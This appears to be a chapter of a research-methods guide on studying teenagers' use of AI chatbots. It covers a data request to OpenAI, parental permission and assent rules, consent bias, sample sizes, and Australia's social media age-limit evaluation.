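| 1. Weekly counts for all EU accounts that OpenAI classes as aged 13 to 19 | Week, country, stated age, predicted age, teen or adult version, model version, active accounts, conversations between 11pm and 5am, conversations flagged for risk of self-harm, crisis referrals shown | To compare referrals before and after the launch, with 18- and 19-year-olds as the comparison group |
| 2. Records of the 1,500 cohort members | Study code, stated age, predicted age and the date of any change, teen or adult version, model version, start time and length of each conversation, whether ChatGPT searched the web, risk flag, referral shown | To check predicted ages against real ones, and to link referrals to later mood |
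| 3. Documents | Dated lists of changes to models and safeguards, A/B test results for the teen version, OpenAI's own estimates of errors in age prediction | To avoid mistaking a change in the flagging software for a change in teenagers |

The request covers 1 August 2025 to 31 January 2027, so the team can compare the months after the launch with the same months a year earlier. The team would not request message text, because neither question requires it and leaving it out makes it easier to argue that the request is proportionate. Part 1 leaves out counts below ten to avoid identifying anyone. The team would work on Part 2 in the secure environment and delete the linked records on a date fixed in the application.

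With 1,500 linked members, the study could answer the second question fairly precisely. If 30% of them had the adult version, the margin of error would be about 2.3 percentage points. The 30% figure would apply to teenagers like those in the cohort, who may be more honest about their age than other teenagers.

The team should expect three objections from OpenAI. First, it may say that it doesn't store some of these fields. Outsiders can only guess at what it stores, so the team should check the data catalogue and describe each field by its purpose as well as its name. Second, it may object to sharing predicted ages. Van de Kerkhof considers it unclear whether researchers can request information that a company has inferred about its users, so the application should explain why stated ages aren't enough. Third, it may object to sharing records from before its duties began, and no decision has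 yet settled whether a company has to share them.

The field on web searches is there in case the coordinator decides that only search is covered. The team could then restrict Part 2 to conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web, and ask OpenAI to restrict the counts in Part 1 in the same way. This would probably exclude most of the conversations in which teenagers confide, but the team could still find out how many minors ChatGPT treats as adults.

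## Parental permission and the child's own agreement

In the sample request, researchers can link OpenAI's records to 1,500 teenagers only because those teenagers agreed. They would normally have to ask the parents too, which is difficult when a study is about something teenagers hide from their parents. If the 14-year-old's mother gets a letter about research on teenagers who confide in chatbots, she may learn that her daughter confides in one, which her daughter has told nobody.

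### Why children get extra protection

Researchers usually need both a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, called assent, because children need more protection than adults. The South African case study *Parental waivers to enable adolescent participation in certain forms of health research* explains that international guidelines treat children as more at risk of harm from research and less able to protect themselves by refusing, because they lack full legal capacity. *The Use of Waivers of Guardian Permission in the United States* (Stiles-Shields, Shenberger and colleagues, 2026) also points to past abuses such as the Willowbrook study, in which researchers deliberately infected children with hepatitis at a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities.

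The US rules are unusually detailed, so teams in other countries can use them as a checklist. HHS, the US health department, issued them in 1983 as Subpart D of its research regulations, 45 CFR 46. The latest amendment made no substantive change (Federal Register, 2024). The rules cover only research that HHS conducts or supports, though many universities apply them more widely. The regulations exempt many surveys of adults but no surveys of children, even anonymous ones.

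### The four US categories

The ethics committee first decides whether a study involves more than minimal risk. Under HHS guidance, a risk is minimal if the harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

| Category | What the committee has to find | Parents who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk (section 404) | The risk is no more than minimal. | One, if the committee considers that enough |
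| Greater risk with a prospect of direct benefit (405) | The expected benefit to these children justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as with the available alternatives. | One, if the committee considers that enough |
| Minor increase over minimal risk, no direct benefit (406) | The study resembles situations these children already face or can expect, and is likely to produce vital knowledge about a disorder or condition they have. | Both |
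| National review (407) | The study fits no other category but could help with a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare. The US health secretary then decides, after consulting experts and the public. | Both |

One parent's permission is enough in any category if the other parent is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or has no legal responsibility for the child.

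"Daily life" is ambiguous because some children's daily lives are dangerous. In 2004, the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, recommended using the lives of average, healthy children as the standard, so that researchers can't expose a bullied girl to more risk just because she is used to it. Similarly, so many teenagers use chatbots that a research team could call any conversation with one a risk of daily life, even though a popular chatbot can be unsafe.

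An anonymous school survey about chatbots and mood would normally count as minimal risk, even with questions about suicide. In a trial that Madelyn Gould and colleagues published in 2005, more than 2,000 American high school students answered a questionnaire with or without such questions, and those who were asked about suicide were no more distressed afterwards than the others.

Passive sensing is probably minimal risk too if the software records only which apps a child opens and when. Software that records typing also captures passwords and messages to friends, so a leak could do much more damage. The committee can consider safeguards when it judges the risk.

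Collecting chat histories is harder to classify. If the committee finds more than minimal risk, the study may not fit the second category, because donating her chats doesn't directly benefit the girl. The second category also covers monitoring that is likely to contribute to a child's wellbeing, so the team could argue that it will spot teenagers in danger, but this is credible only if somebody reads the chats soon after they arrive. The third category requires a disorder or condition, and using a chatbot is neither. That leaves national review, so the team would do better to reduce the risk to a minimal level. For example, a program on the girl's device could label her conversations by purpose and send only the labels.

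A trial that blocks a chatbot at night for teenagers who already use it probably belongs in the first or second category, depending on how the committee judges the risk of losing the chatbot's support. Better sleep would be a direct benefit. A trial that gives companions to lonely children lacks equipoise, as explained earlier, and would probably not qualify for the second category either.

### British and European practice

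Neither Britain nor the EU has a single set of categories like these for social research, so a lot depends on national custom and the local ethics committee. *Observational research with adolescents* (Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo et al., 2013) reported that Danes had some say over their own health, social and educational matters from the age of 12. In the UK, a sufficiently mature child under 16 could consent to medical treatment on their own. But the body then overseeing British ethics committees considered parental consent to research an ethical requirement even where it wasn't a legal one.

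Some European committees accept opt-out permission, in which parents get a letter and reply only if they object. *The Feasibility of a Novel School Peer-Led Mentoring Model* describes an English school project in which only 26% of opt-in forms came back in the first phase, after which the ethics committee approved an opt-out. For *Parents’ perceptions of parental consent procedures for social science research*, Van Woudenberg, Rozendaal and Buijzen (2023) showed 156 Dutch parents videos of different kinds of classroom research. The parents generally preferred opt-in, but they rated opt-out about as appropriate as opt-in for questionnaires in secondary schools.

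European researchers often confuse agreement to take part in a study with the legal basis for processing personal data. Agreement to take part is an ethical matter between the researchers and the family. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately requires a legal basis for processing the data, which can be consent, though universities often rely on the public interest instead. A team can therefore ask a girl and her mother to agree to the study and still process the girl's answers on the basis of public interest. If the study records her depression scores, which are health data, the team must also meet one of the GDPR's additional conditions for such data, such as the one that covers research.

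The legal basis for using the girl's data matters if she leaves the study after two years. If it was consent, the team can't go on using her data on that basis once she withdraws it. If it was public interest, the law may allow the team to keep the data it has. The information sheet has to explain which basis applies. If the team promised to delete her chats on request, it should do so in either case.

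In *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition*, Koning and van der Rijst (2026) write that the GDPR led ethics committees to urge opt-in permission. They quote Article 8, which requires a parent's consent for a child under 16, but that article does not set an age of consent for school research. It applies only to online services that are offered directly to children and rely on consent, and countries can lower the age to 13, as the UK has done. Research teams should still expect institutions to be cautious. For the German health survey described in *Online Survey for the Assessment of Generic Health Literacy among Adolescents*, a data protection officer required written consent from both the adolescents and their parents, even at 17.

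Researchers cannot ask for consent from the millions of children whose records an AI company might supply as weekly counts. The eSafety Commissioner's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) faced a similar problem with Australian administrative data. Its ethics committee waived consent because the data were de-identified, the risk was low and asking everyone was impractical. The same reasons could justify a waiver for the counts in the sample request, but not for the records of the 1,500 cohort members, whom the team can easily ask.

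### Assent, refusal and turning 18

Assent means that the child actively agrees. A boy who says nothing while a teacher hands out tablets hasn't given it.

The US rules set no minimum age for assent. Instead, the ethics committee considers the children's age, maturity and psychological state. An 8-year-old mainly needs to know what will happen, how long it will take and whether it might be upsetting. A 15-year-old should get much the same information as an adult. Research cited by Ruiz-Canela and colleagues found that 10-to-15-year-olds understood their rights in research almost as well as adults, and that 14-year-olds reasoned as competently as adults about hypothetical medical treatment. Donating three years of private conversations is different because the harm may come much later, so researchers should check that each child understands. A study listed in the review *Missing assent* asked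 14-to-17-year-olds four questions about procedures, risks and benefits, and excluded anyone who couldn't answer them all within three attempts. A cohort study could instead invite teenagers who fail such a test to fill in the questionnaires without donating chats.

If a child refuses, she stays out of the study, even if both parents have said yes. The US rules make an exception for research that offers a child an important benefit she can't get elsewhere, but a study that only observes her offers no such benefit.

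Researchers usually ask parents first, but HHS guidance allows them to ask the child first in some minimal-risk studies. That order suits research on chatbots because children can read the invitation letter before their parents do, and those who are worried by it can decline without anyone at home knowing they were asked.

A teenager's agreement at 14 shouldn't bind her at 16. At each wave, the team should remind her what it collects and ask for her agreement again, with a separate choice for questionnaires, phone records, chats and links to school or company records. In the Australian evaluation, participants are asked to agree to each activity separately, and those aged 14 and over can consent to some data linkage without a parent. If the team adds a new kind of data, it should also ask the parents for permission again.

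When a participant reaches the legal age of consent, which is 18 in most US states, a parent's permission and her own earlier assent are no longer enough. The team needs her full consent before it contacts her for another wave. It also needs her consent to keep analysing old data that can still identify her, unless the ethics committee waives this. Some participants will have moved and changed their phone numbers by then, so the original application should explain what will happen to their data if the team can't find them.

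### An explanation for a 13-year-old

The following text could introduce the collection of chat histories. Parents would get a longer version, because a permission form has to cover everything an adult's consent form would, according to Brown University's *Children in Research*.

> We want to find out how talking to AI chatbots affects people your age, so we'd like you to share your ChatGPT chats from the past six months. A program on your own phone or laptop will take out names, addresses and phone numbers, but it may miss some. You can then read what's left and delete anything you want to keep private, without telling us why. We'll store your chats under a code instead of your name. A computer will sort them, and a few trained people on our team will read some of them. We won't show them to your parents, your school or OpenAI, but if we think you or someone else is in serious danger, we'll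 tell someone who can help, and we'll try to talk to you first. It may be weeks before we read your chats, so if you need help now, please use the phone numbers below. You can say no, even if your parents said yes, and you can do our surveys without sharing your chats. If you change your mind later, tell us and we'll delete them, but we can't change results we've already published.

A researcher could then ask the child to explain in her own words who will see the chats and when the team would tell someone about them. Teenagers should test the text before the study starts, and the team must make sure every promise in it is true.

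### Who is missing when parents have to agree

Suppose 200 of a school's 1,000 pupils secretly confide in chatbots. Some of them never take a study's permission form home, so only 35% get a parent's permission to join, compared with 65% of the other pupils. The sample then contains 70 secret confiders and 520 others, so the researchers estimate that 11.9% of pupils confide secretly, when the true share is 20%.

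Whether a biased share also biases the comparison between confiders and other pupils depends on which confiders are missing. In the next table, 40% of the confiders are depressed, and the depressed ones are the least willing to ask their parents. Only 20% of them get permission, compared with 45% of the other confiders.

| | All pupils | Depressed | Pupils with permission | Depressed pupils with permission |
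|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret confiders | 200 | 80 (40%) | 70 | 16 (22.9%) |
| Others | 800 | 160 (20%) | 520 | 104 (20%) |

The difference in depression shrinks from 20 percentage points to about three. A larger sample recruited the same way would have the same problem.

The numbers are invented, but requiring permission does reduce participation a great deal. Koning and van der Rijst cite a meta-analysis in which 30–60% of pupils took part under opt-in permission, compared with 90–100% under opt-out. *Parents’ views of psychological research with children* cites a study related to sexuality in which only 30–40% of parents agreed. For the experiment in *I am here for you*, researchers recruited parents through an online survey platform and relied on them to pass a link to their children, so only teenagers whose parents passed it on could take part.

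It is less clear which children opt-in consent leaves out. Koning and van der Rijst followed 691 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 17 in a study of alcohol use that switched from opt-out to opt-in consent between waves. Only 50.9% had consent at the next wave. Those without it were older and more often girls, and the researchers concluded that they weren't particularly an at-risk group. This is only partly reassuring because the missing pupils also drank more, although drinking didn't predict consent once the researchers accounted for other factors. Pupils aged 16 and over could decide for themselves, and the study didn't separate their refusals from refusals by parents.

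Koning and van der Rijst's explanation for the missing pupils is also shaky. They suggest that protective parents withheld consent, and say that strict rules about alcohol predicted this, but in their results pupils who reported stricter rules were more likely to have consent. If it really is harder to get permission for girls, that is a particular problem for research on chatbots, because girls and young women had about twice the odds of seeking mental health advice from chatbots in the survey by McBain and colleagues.

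Young people who take part in a study may still not answer candidly. In a study of 12-to-17-year-olds cited by Ruiz-Canela and colleagues, 8% would report suicidal thoughts if researchers promised confidentiality, but only 1% would if researchers were going to tell their parents.

A letter sent only to the parents of known chatbot users reveals that their child uses chatbots. The team can avoid this by writing to every family in a year group about "technology, friendships and mood". The letter still has to mention chatbots and the questions about mental health, because parents can't give meaningful permission for something the team has hidden.

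### Should researchers ever skip the parents?

Supporters of waiving permission argue that asking parents can do more harm than the study. Stiles-Shields and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly 40% of LGBTQ+ young people said they wouldn't take part in research that required a guardian's permission, because they feared an unsupportive family would find out about their identity. A girl who talks to a chatbot about being gay could face the same danger. Supporters also point out that many US states let minors, some as young as 12, get mental health treatment without a guardian's consent. They add that when studies exclude teenagers who hide things from their parents, researchers learn the least about a group that may have the greatest need for help.

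Opponents can reply that parents are the one safeguard that doesn't depend on the researchers. A mother may know that her son will agree to anything for a gift card, or notice that he is upset after each questionnaire. Consenting to research also differs from consenting to treatment, which is meant to help the patient. Parents who later discover that a school helped researchers collect their child's private conversations may distrust every future study.

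Practical evidence on waiving parental permission is limited. Stiles-Shields and colleagues reviewed 49 American randomised trials of digital mental and behavioural health programmes for young people, of which 21 had waived permission and 28 had required it. The trials with waivers kept an average of 77% of participants to follow-up, compared with 89% in those that required permission. Such losses would weaken a cohort study, but the waiver may not have caused them. Trials with waivers mostly recruited online, while the others often recruited in clinics and met participants in person.

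The two groups of trials were about equally likely to ask about suicidal thoughts, and the reviewers suspect that committees interpret the same rules differently. They couldn't check this, because published papers rarely show which teams asked for a waiver and were refused. They also counted a trial as having a waiver if it mentioned the teenagers' assent but not parental permission, so some of the 21 may have obtained permission without reporting it.

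Committees can reach different decisions about parental permission, as two studies of LGBTQ+ young people show. *Engaging LGBTQ+ Youth in Human-Centered Design of a Digital Health Intervention*, which ran on the chat platform Discord, received a waiver because asking parents could expose participants to harm and bias the sample. *Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment*, a smartphone survey about suicidal thoughts, needed parental permission for everyone aged 13 to 17. Suicidal thoughts are a riskier topic, which may justify the difference, but teenagers are also especially likely to hide them.

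### The legal conditions and the substitutes

American committees can waive parental permission in two ways. The first is the general waiver of consent, which also applies to adults. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists its main conditions: the research involves no more than minimal risk, the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, and the research isn't practicable without it. Some committees consider the last condition met only if the team can't reach the parents, which is rarely true in a school. Others accept that research is impracticable if requiring permission would badly bias the sample. For *Teen Dating Violence Victimization*, a survey in six American high schools, the University of Illinois committee waived active consent partly to keep the sample large and representative.

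Longitudinal studies can get this waiver too. *Contraceptive care and method use by sexual and gender minority status* followed patients of family planning clinics in Wisconsin and included 15- to 17-year-olds without parental consent.

The second way, section 408(c), is for groups whom parental permission wouldn't reasonably protect, such as neglected or abused children. The committee must replace parental permission with another protection, and the waiver can't conflict with federal, state or local law. In American schools, for example, the federal Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment gives parents rights over surveys about pupils' mental health problems. If a team tests a chatbot as a medical product, the Food and Drug Administration's rules may also apply, and they have no equivalent of section 408(c), according to Emory University's *Waiver of Parental Permission*.

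Professional guidance goes further than the law. According to Stiles-Shields and colleagues, the Society for Adolescent Health and Medicine recommended in 2025 that researchers shouldn't need parental permission for minimal-risk studies of adolescents aged 14 and over. Company funders may leave open whether parental permission is needed. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) asked applicants to explain how they would obtain assent, and to cover parental consent "where appropriate".

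HHS guidance suggests two substitutes for a parent. A child advocate looks after the child's interests and should be independent of the research team. An assent monitor could sit in on the explanation and stop the process if a child seems confused or pressured. In *Co-design of a digital health intervention*, a Kenyan study of contraception, the team trained staff to protect participants' privacy and encouraged 15-to-17-year-olds to talk to a trusted adult before joining. A school study could pay for an hour with a youth worker who has no connection to the researchers.

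In chatbot research, the case for waiving parental permission is strongest for a short anonymous survey of pupils aged 14 and over. It is weakest for collecting chat histories over several years, because this carries more risk and researchers need a parent's cooperation when a child moves or gets into trouble. A team could therefore ask parents' permission for the long-term cohort and seek a waiver, or at least an opt-out, for an anonymous survey in the same schools.

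In the invented school, that survey would show that 20% of pupils confide secretly and that 40% of those pupils are depressed. The researchers could then give more weight to the depressed confiders in the cohort. This weighting has the same limits as weighting for night-time users, and it also assumes that cohort members answer as candidly as pupils in the anonymous survey.

### Parents, friends and payment

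Permitting a child to take part doesn't give a parent the right to read her answers. The permission form should say that parents can see the blank questionnaire but not the completed one, unless the team has to act on a danger. Otherwise, some parents will assume that they can see their child's answers, as they would a school report.

The law can complicate this promise. The HIPAA Journal's *OCR Reminds Regulated Entities of Obligation to Provide Parental Access* reports that US officials have reminded health providers of parents' right to see their children's medical records. A clinic that runs a study should keep participants' research answers out of those records wherever the law allows, and get legal advice before it promises a teenager confidentiality.

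Parents can also find out by accident. The eSafety Commissioner acknowledges that a parent may be in the room while a child fills in the survey, so its team warns children about sensitive questions and lets them choose whether to see those questions. A cohort study should also send neutral reminders, such as "Your survey is ready" rather than "Tell us about your AI companion", because they may be visible on a locked phone.

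The girl's chats also include information about other people. She may have typed that a friend is pregnant, or pasted in a whole argument from a group chat and asked who was right. Her friends haven't agreed to anything, and someone at the same school might recognize them even with their names removed. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle school pupils tried to spot an AI in a group conversation, and the researchers replaced a pupil's messages with a label if consent or assent was missing. That kept the order of the conversation but hid what those pupils had written. A donation program could do the same with pasted messages. The team should also agree never to quote or study the friends, because collecting identifiable information about them could make them research participants too.

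Payment should compensate children for their time without persuading them to share something they would rather keep private. The Australian evaluation pays for each activity. A chatbot study should pay the same amount however many messages a child deletes. It should never pay by the conversation, because that would reward children for using the chatbot more. Some of the money should go to the child, because a parent who wants the payment may press a reluctant child to continue. If a study waives parental permission, a gift card sent to the home could reveal to parents that their child is taking part.

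### Children in care and in unsafe homes

Children in foster care may have particular reasons to confide in a chatbot, but researchers often leave them out of studies because it is hard to tell who can give permission. The foster parent may not have the legal authority. In the US, permission must come from a parent or from someone who can consent to the child's general medical care under state or local law, which may mean a government agency. In England, a local authority with a care order shares parental responsibility with the parents, and foster carers usually have none.

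American rules add protections for wards of the state when research falls in the third or fourth risk category. The research has to concern their status as wards or take place in a setting where most of the children aren't wards, such as an ordinary school. Each ward also needs an advocate who is independent of the researchers and the guardian organisation, though one advocate can serve several children. The rules don't require advocates for minimal-risk studies, but a cohort study could provide them anyway, since a child in care may change homes between waves and need one adult who knows what the child agreed to.

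A permission form can endanger a child in an unsafe home, for example if her father learns from it that researchers will read chats in which she describes his violence. Section 408(c) exists for such cases, but a school team usually can't tell in advance which children are at risk. The team could work with a refuge or youth service that already knows some of these children, and apply for a waiver for that group alone, with an advocate for each child. In ordinary schools, every pupil should be able to decline privately before any letter goes home, and the team should never ask why.

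## Recruiting and keeping a large enough sample

Even after families give permission, a study can still fail because too few join or too many leave. Before recruiting, researchers should therefore calculate how many participants they need at the end and estimate how many will drop out.

### How many teenagers a cohort needs

Cohort studies usually aim for the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect as the school trials described earlier, which is known as 80% power. To detect a correlation r, a study needs about

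n = (2.8 / r)²

people, where 2.8 again reflects the 80% chance and the 5% significance level. A correlation of 0.10 takes 784 people and one of 0.05 takes 3,136, so halving the effect quadruples the sample.

Correlations this small can still matter, because most teenagers don't confide in chatbots. If 10% do, and they score 0.2 SD higher than the rest on a depression questionnaire (the one-point threshold set earlier), the correlation is 0.06. Detecting it takes about 2,180 teenagers. Errors in self-reported use and the similarity of pupils at the same school raise that number.

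A study needs these sample sizes at its last wave. If it loses 10% of its remaining members at each of four follow-ups, it keeps 0.9⁴, or about 65.6%, of the people it started with. To finish with 3,136 people, it has to start with 3,136 / 0.656, or about 4,780.

It is easy to make a mistake when adjusting the sample size for expected dropout. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a cohort of Australians aged 10 to 15. The researchers needed 321 adolescents and expected to lose 30%, so they aimed for 417, which is 321 plus 30%. But losing 30% of 417 would leave only 292. They should have divided 321 by 0.7, which gives 459. The baseline survey was started by 375 matched pairs of parents and adolescents.

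A team can follow fewer teenagers if it screens first and recruits equal numbers of confiders and non-confiders. It then needs 784 teenagers instead of 2,180 to detect a difference of 0.2 SD. To find 392 confiders, the team would have to give a short questionnaire to about 3,900 teenagers, but that costs much less than years of follow-up. However, the confiders will have already started confiding when they join, so the team can't observe what they were like before.

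### Rare outcomes

For an outcome that people either have or don't have, the number needed in each group is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' risks and 7.84 is 2.8 squared. Telling a risk of 1.0% a year from one of 1.5% takes about 7,700 people in each group. If only one teenager in ten confides in a chatbot, the groups are far from equal, and the cohort needs about 50,000 members. In the earlier example, confiding doubled the risk of going to hospital after a suicide attempt from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. Detecting that within a year would take about 165,000 teenagers, roughly 14 times as many as the ABCD study recruited.

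A case-control study of the same question needs far fewer participants. If 10% of teenagers who haven't attempted suicide have confided in a chatbot, and confiding doubles the odds of an attempt, researchers need about 280 teenagers who have attempted suicide (the cases) and 280 who haven't. With four comparison teenagers per case, 200 cases would be enough. Dated chat histories would help, because an attempt may affect how a teenager remembers what she used before it.

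Health records already contain the outcome for whole populations, but they don't show who confides in a chatbot. Researchers could add a few questions about chatbots to a very large school survey and, with permission, link the answers to hospital records. Incident reports, described earlier, may be the only way to notice harms that nobody thought to ask about.

### New cohort or existing one

An existing cohort already has data from its members' earlier years, which a new cohort can't go back and collect. The ABCD study began recruiting in 2016, so it has years of data on its members' mood and sleep from before ChatGPT existed. But its members are now about 17 to 21, so questions added today would reveal little about 14-year-olds. Britain's large birth cohorts have the same problem. Members of the Millennium Cohort Study are in their mid-twenties, and the newest national cohort, Generation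 New Era, follows babies.

Existing cohorts also have crowded questionnaires and long gaps between waves. A new team could probably add at most four or five questions a year, and couldn't expect the monthly checks that the target trial requires. The members' original consent is unlikely to cover chat histories.

Published papers are a poor guide to whether a cohort's questionnaire now covers AI, because they appear years after participants answer the questions. *Social media use, smoking expectancies, and nicotine experimentation in early adolescents*, for example, uses ABCD data from roughly 2018 to 2022. Researchers should check the current wave's questionnaire and ask the cohort's managers what they plan for the next wave.

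Australia's evaluation of its social media age limit does include a question on AI. It asks children, about their time outside school and work, "how often do you use any AI chatbots, AI assistants or AI companions". The question is easy to answer, but a boy who checks football scores every day gives the same answer as a girl who confides every night. With room for only four questions, a cohort could ask:

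- On how many of the past 28 days did you talk to an AI chatbot about your feelings or a personal problem?
- Which chatbot did you use most for this?
- On how many of those days was it after 11pm?
- Have you talked to a person about the same things?

The first question matches the definition of exposure in the target trial, so its answers could be combined with those from a new cohort. The best plan is to use older cohorts to study 17-to-21-year-olds and a new one to follow children from age 10.

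### Australia's evaluation

The most complete current model for such a cohort is the Australian evaluation, which the eSafety Commissioner runs with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. It follows 4,121 young people, aged 10 to 16 at the start, and one parent of each. They answer surveys before the age limit and about 3, 6, 12 and 24 months after it. The team also plans interviews and group discussions with around 20 children and 20 parents at both 12 and 24 months. Some families have agreed to phone tracking or to links with school and health records.

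#### Recruitment and baseline

Only 574 of the pairs came from a panel recruited at random from the population. The other 3,547 came from three commercial panels that people choose to join. The Commissioner considered a large random sample too expensive, and too slow to recruit before the law took effect. Quotas made the sample resemble Australian children in age, sex and region, but the Commissioner acknowledges that panels tend to miss children in care, refugee families and people in very remote areas.

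Parliament had passed the law a year before it took effect on 10 December 2025, yet the baseline survey was rushed. The ethics committee approved the study on 10 November, and the first panel began a trial launch the same day. According to the eSafety Commissioner's technical report, the team was still changing questions after the survey had started, partly because children were taking a median of 32 minutes to complete it instead of the planned 20. The random panel finished on 1 December, but the three commercial panels stayed open until 19 December, nine days after the law took effect. Any answers from those nine days aren't a true baseline, and analysts should check whether the results change without them.

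Even the earlier answers don't show what life was like before the policy, since 92% of the young people had already heard of the age limit. With only one survey wave before the law, researchers also can't check whether the children's wellbeing was already rising or falling.

#### Who took part in what

Two of the four panels, with 3,036 pairs between them, offered phone tracking and record linkage.

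| Part | Agreed | Completed the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Phone tracking | 940 (31%) | 318 installed the app, and 127 were still active at the end of May 2026 |
| Link to school test results | 1,141 (38%) | 443 returned the form |
| Link to health service and prescription records | 933 (31%) | 283 returned the form |

For each part, more than 60% of the families who agreed to it never completed the next step. Families received the linkage forms by email after the survey and earned A$5 for returning one. A chatbot study should have families sign the forms and install the software during the first session. Bilston and colleagues already met each family on a video call to confirm eligibility, and a similar call could include both tasks.

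The remaining samples are too small for much of what the team hopes to learn. With 127 phones, the team can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.25 or more. Among the 283 children with linked health records, an outcome that affects 1% of children a year would affect about three of them each year. The Commissioner plans to invite families again at later waves, so both samples may grow.

#### Retention

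How a study recruits people strongly affects how many stay. The fieldwork company expected 78% of the random panel to remain after two years, compared with 8% of the commercial panels. To finish with 3,136 people, a study would have to start with about 4,000 at the random panel's rate or 39,000 at the commercial panels' rate, so a method that costs less per recruit can cost more overall.

Even the forecast for the random panel was too high. The company expected 96% of the parent-child pairs to return at three months, but the eSafety Commissioner's follow-up report shows that 475 of 574 (83%) did. The company based its forecast on the panel's record with adults, whereas this study counts a family only if both parent and child answer. Researchers should keep a child's answers even when the parent misses a wave.

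The Commissioner expects about half of the sample to drop out at each wave, which would leave 450 to 560 pairs at the end. The study could detect a correlation of 0.04 at baseline, but with the final sample it will detect only correlations of about 0.12 or more. In the ABCD study, Nagata's team found coefficients of 0.07 and 0.09 for social media and depression.

#### First results

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law and about three months after it. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, while the share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Among children who still had an account, half said that a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. More parents were unaware that their child used social media (33.3%, up from 23.3%).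 Children used messaging apps and online games more often, but their use of AI chatbots didn't change significantly.

Sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing also stayed about the same. But only about 13% of the children had an account before the law and none afterwards, so these results don't show that losing social media has no effect. If wellbeing had improved by 0.2 SD in that group only, the overall average would have risen by less than 0.03 SD. With 803 children and eSafety's strict 1% significance level, the survey could reliably detect only changes of about 0.11 SD or more, assuming that scores correlate 0.6 between waves.

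The time of year also affects the comparison. The baseline survey took place in November and December, at the end of the Australian school year, and the follow-up took place in March and April. Children reported more homework at the follow-up, which eSafety attributes at least partly to the time of year. The 12- and 24-month surveys will avoid this problem because they fall in the same months as the baseline.

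#### A law that covered everyone

Australia's age limit took effect nationwide on the same day, so no state without the limit was available for comparison. *Impact of the Social Media Minimum Age Act on Australian young people* (Stevic and colleagues, 2026), the study's published protocol, describes a plan to compare young people by whether they lost their accounts and whether they tried to get around the limit. The chosen method adjusts for measured differences between these groups.

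Children choose whether to evade the age limit, so those who do may differ from those who don't. A girl who fakes her age to keep Instagram may be lonelier than one who gives it up, or have more friends there. It might be better to leave out the children who evaded the limit and compare those whose accounts a platform closed with those whom no platform ever asked about their age. Which of these two groups a child falls into depends more on the companies than on the child, though platforms may find some children easier to spot than others.

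The baseline sample also includes 569 participants aged 16, who could keep their accounts and might serve as an older comparison group of the kind described earlier. But more than a third of the participants the law originally covered were 14 or 15 at baseline, and they will all be old enough for an account by the last survey. Researchers who study an age limit on chatbots for several years should therefore recruit many children well below the limit.

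The Commissioner expects the study to provide better evidence that the law contributed to a change than that it caused one.

### How often to measure, and how to keep families

Frequent measurement catches short-lived changes and gets more information from each participant. If monthly depression scores correlate at 0.6, the variance of a three-month average is about 27% lower than that of a single score, and a study comparing these averages needs that many fewer people, in percentage terms. But every extra questionnaire gives families another reason to leave, and a study that loses 1% of its members a month loses 11% in a year.

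A reasonable compromise for a chatbot cohort is a three-minute check every month and a longer survey every six months. Extra surveys, for example after a sudden product change, can go to a random part of the cohort. The Australian team did this at three months, surveying about 1,000 pairs.

Payment helps, but how much it helps depends on what a study asks participants to do. Adolescents in Bilston and colleagues' cohort can earn up to A$190 over 18 months for completing four assessments of about 70 minutes each and four five-day periods with three short surveys a day. The Australian evaluation pays A$15 for each month that a child's phone keeps sending data. It also sends a reminder after one day without activity, and around Christmas 2025 it reminded families to install the app on any new phones.

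A study that relies on email will lose teenagers who change addresses or never check their inbox. The team should also collect the parents' phone numbers and the names of two relatives who would know where the family had moved. It should still invite teenagers who miss a wave to the next one. Schools can help the team keep in touch with pupils until they leave. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* used an Australian cohort recruited through schools with parents' written permission, and its analysis still included 1,195 members after about ten waves.

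Researchers can find teenagers quickly by advertising on social media, but O'Dea, McKenzie and Torok (2026), in *How Australia's social media minimum age law may reshape research recruitment*, expect the age limit to stop these advertisements from reaching many 13-to-15-year-olds. Researchers will then depend more on schools, clinics and parents, who decide which teenagers hear about a study. Volunteers also tend to come from particular kinds of family. Bilston and colleagues recruited through advertisements, flyers and mailing lists, and 83% of the parents in their sample had been to university.

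### When the unhappiest teenagers leave

Selective attrition, in which the people who leave a study differ from those who stay, is a greater danger than random dropout, which only reduces precision. For example, among teenagers who confide in a chatbot, those who were in a low mood at one wave may be less likely to answer the next.

| Mood at the earlier wave | Confiders | Depressed at the next wave | Confiders who answer | Depressed among those who answer |
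|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Not low | 300 | 30 | 270 | 27 |
| All | 400 | 90 (22.5%) | 320 | 57 (17.8%) |

The study would underestimate depression among confiders by nearly five percentage points. If fewer non-confiders dropped out, it would also underestimate the difference between the groups.

Weighting can correct this. Half of the teenagers with an earlier low mood answered, so each one who did counts twice, and each of the other respondents counts 1.11 times. The estimate returns to 90 out of 400. The Australian team uses a more elaborate version. It predicts with a model, based on baseline answers, how likely each family is to return, gives more weight to returning families who resemble those who left, then adjusts the sample to match the census.

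Multiple imputation is the main alternative. Software predicts each missing answer from the person's other answers, repeats this many times with some random variation, and combines the results so that the margin of error includes the uncertainty in the predictions. This is especially useful when people miss one wave and return, because researchers can keep the rest of their data. The nicotine study mentioned above left out everyone with missing answers on its main variables, which reduced its sample from the full ABCD cohort of 11,876 to 8,292.

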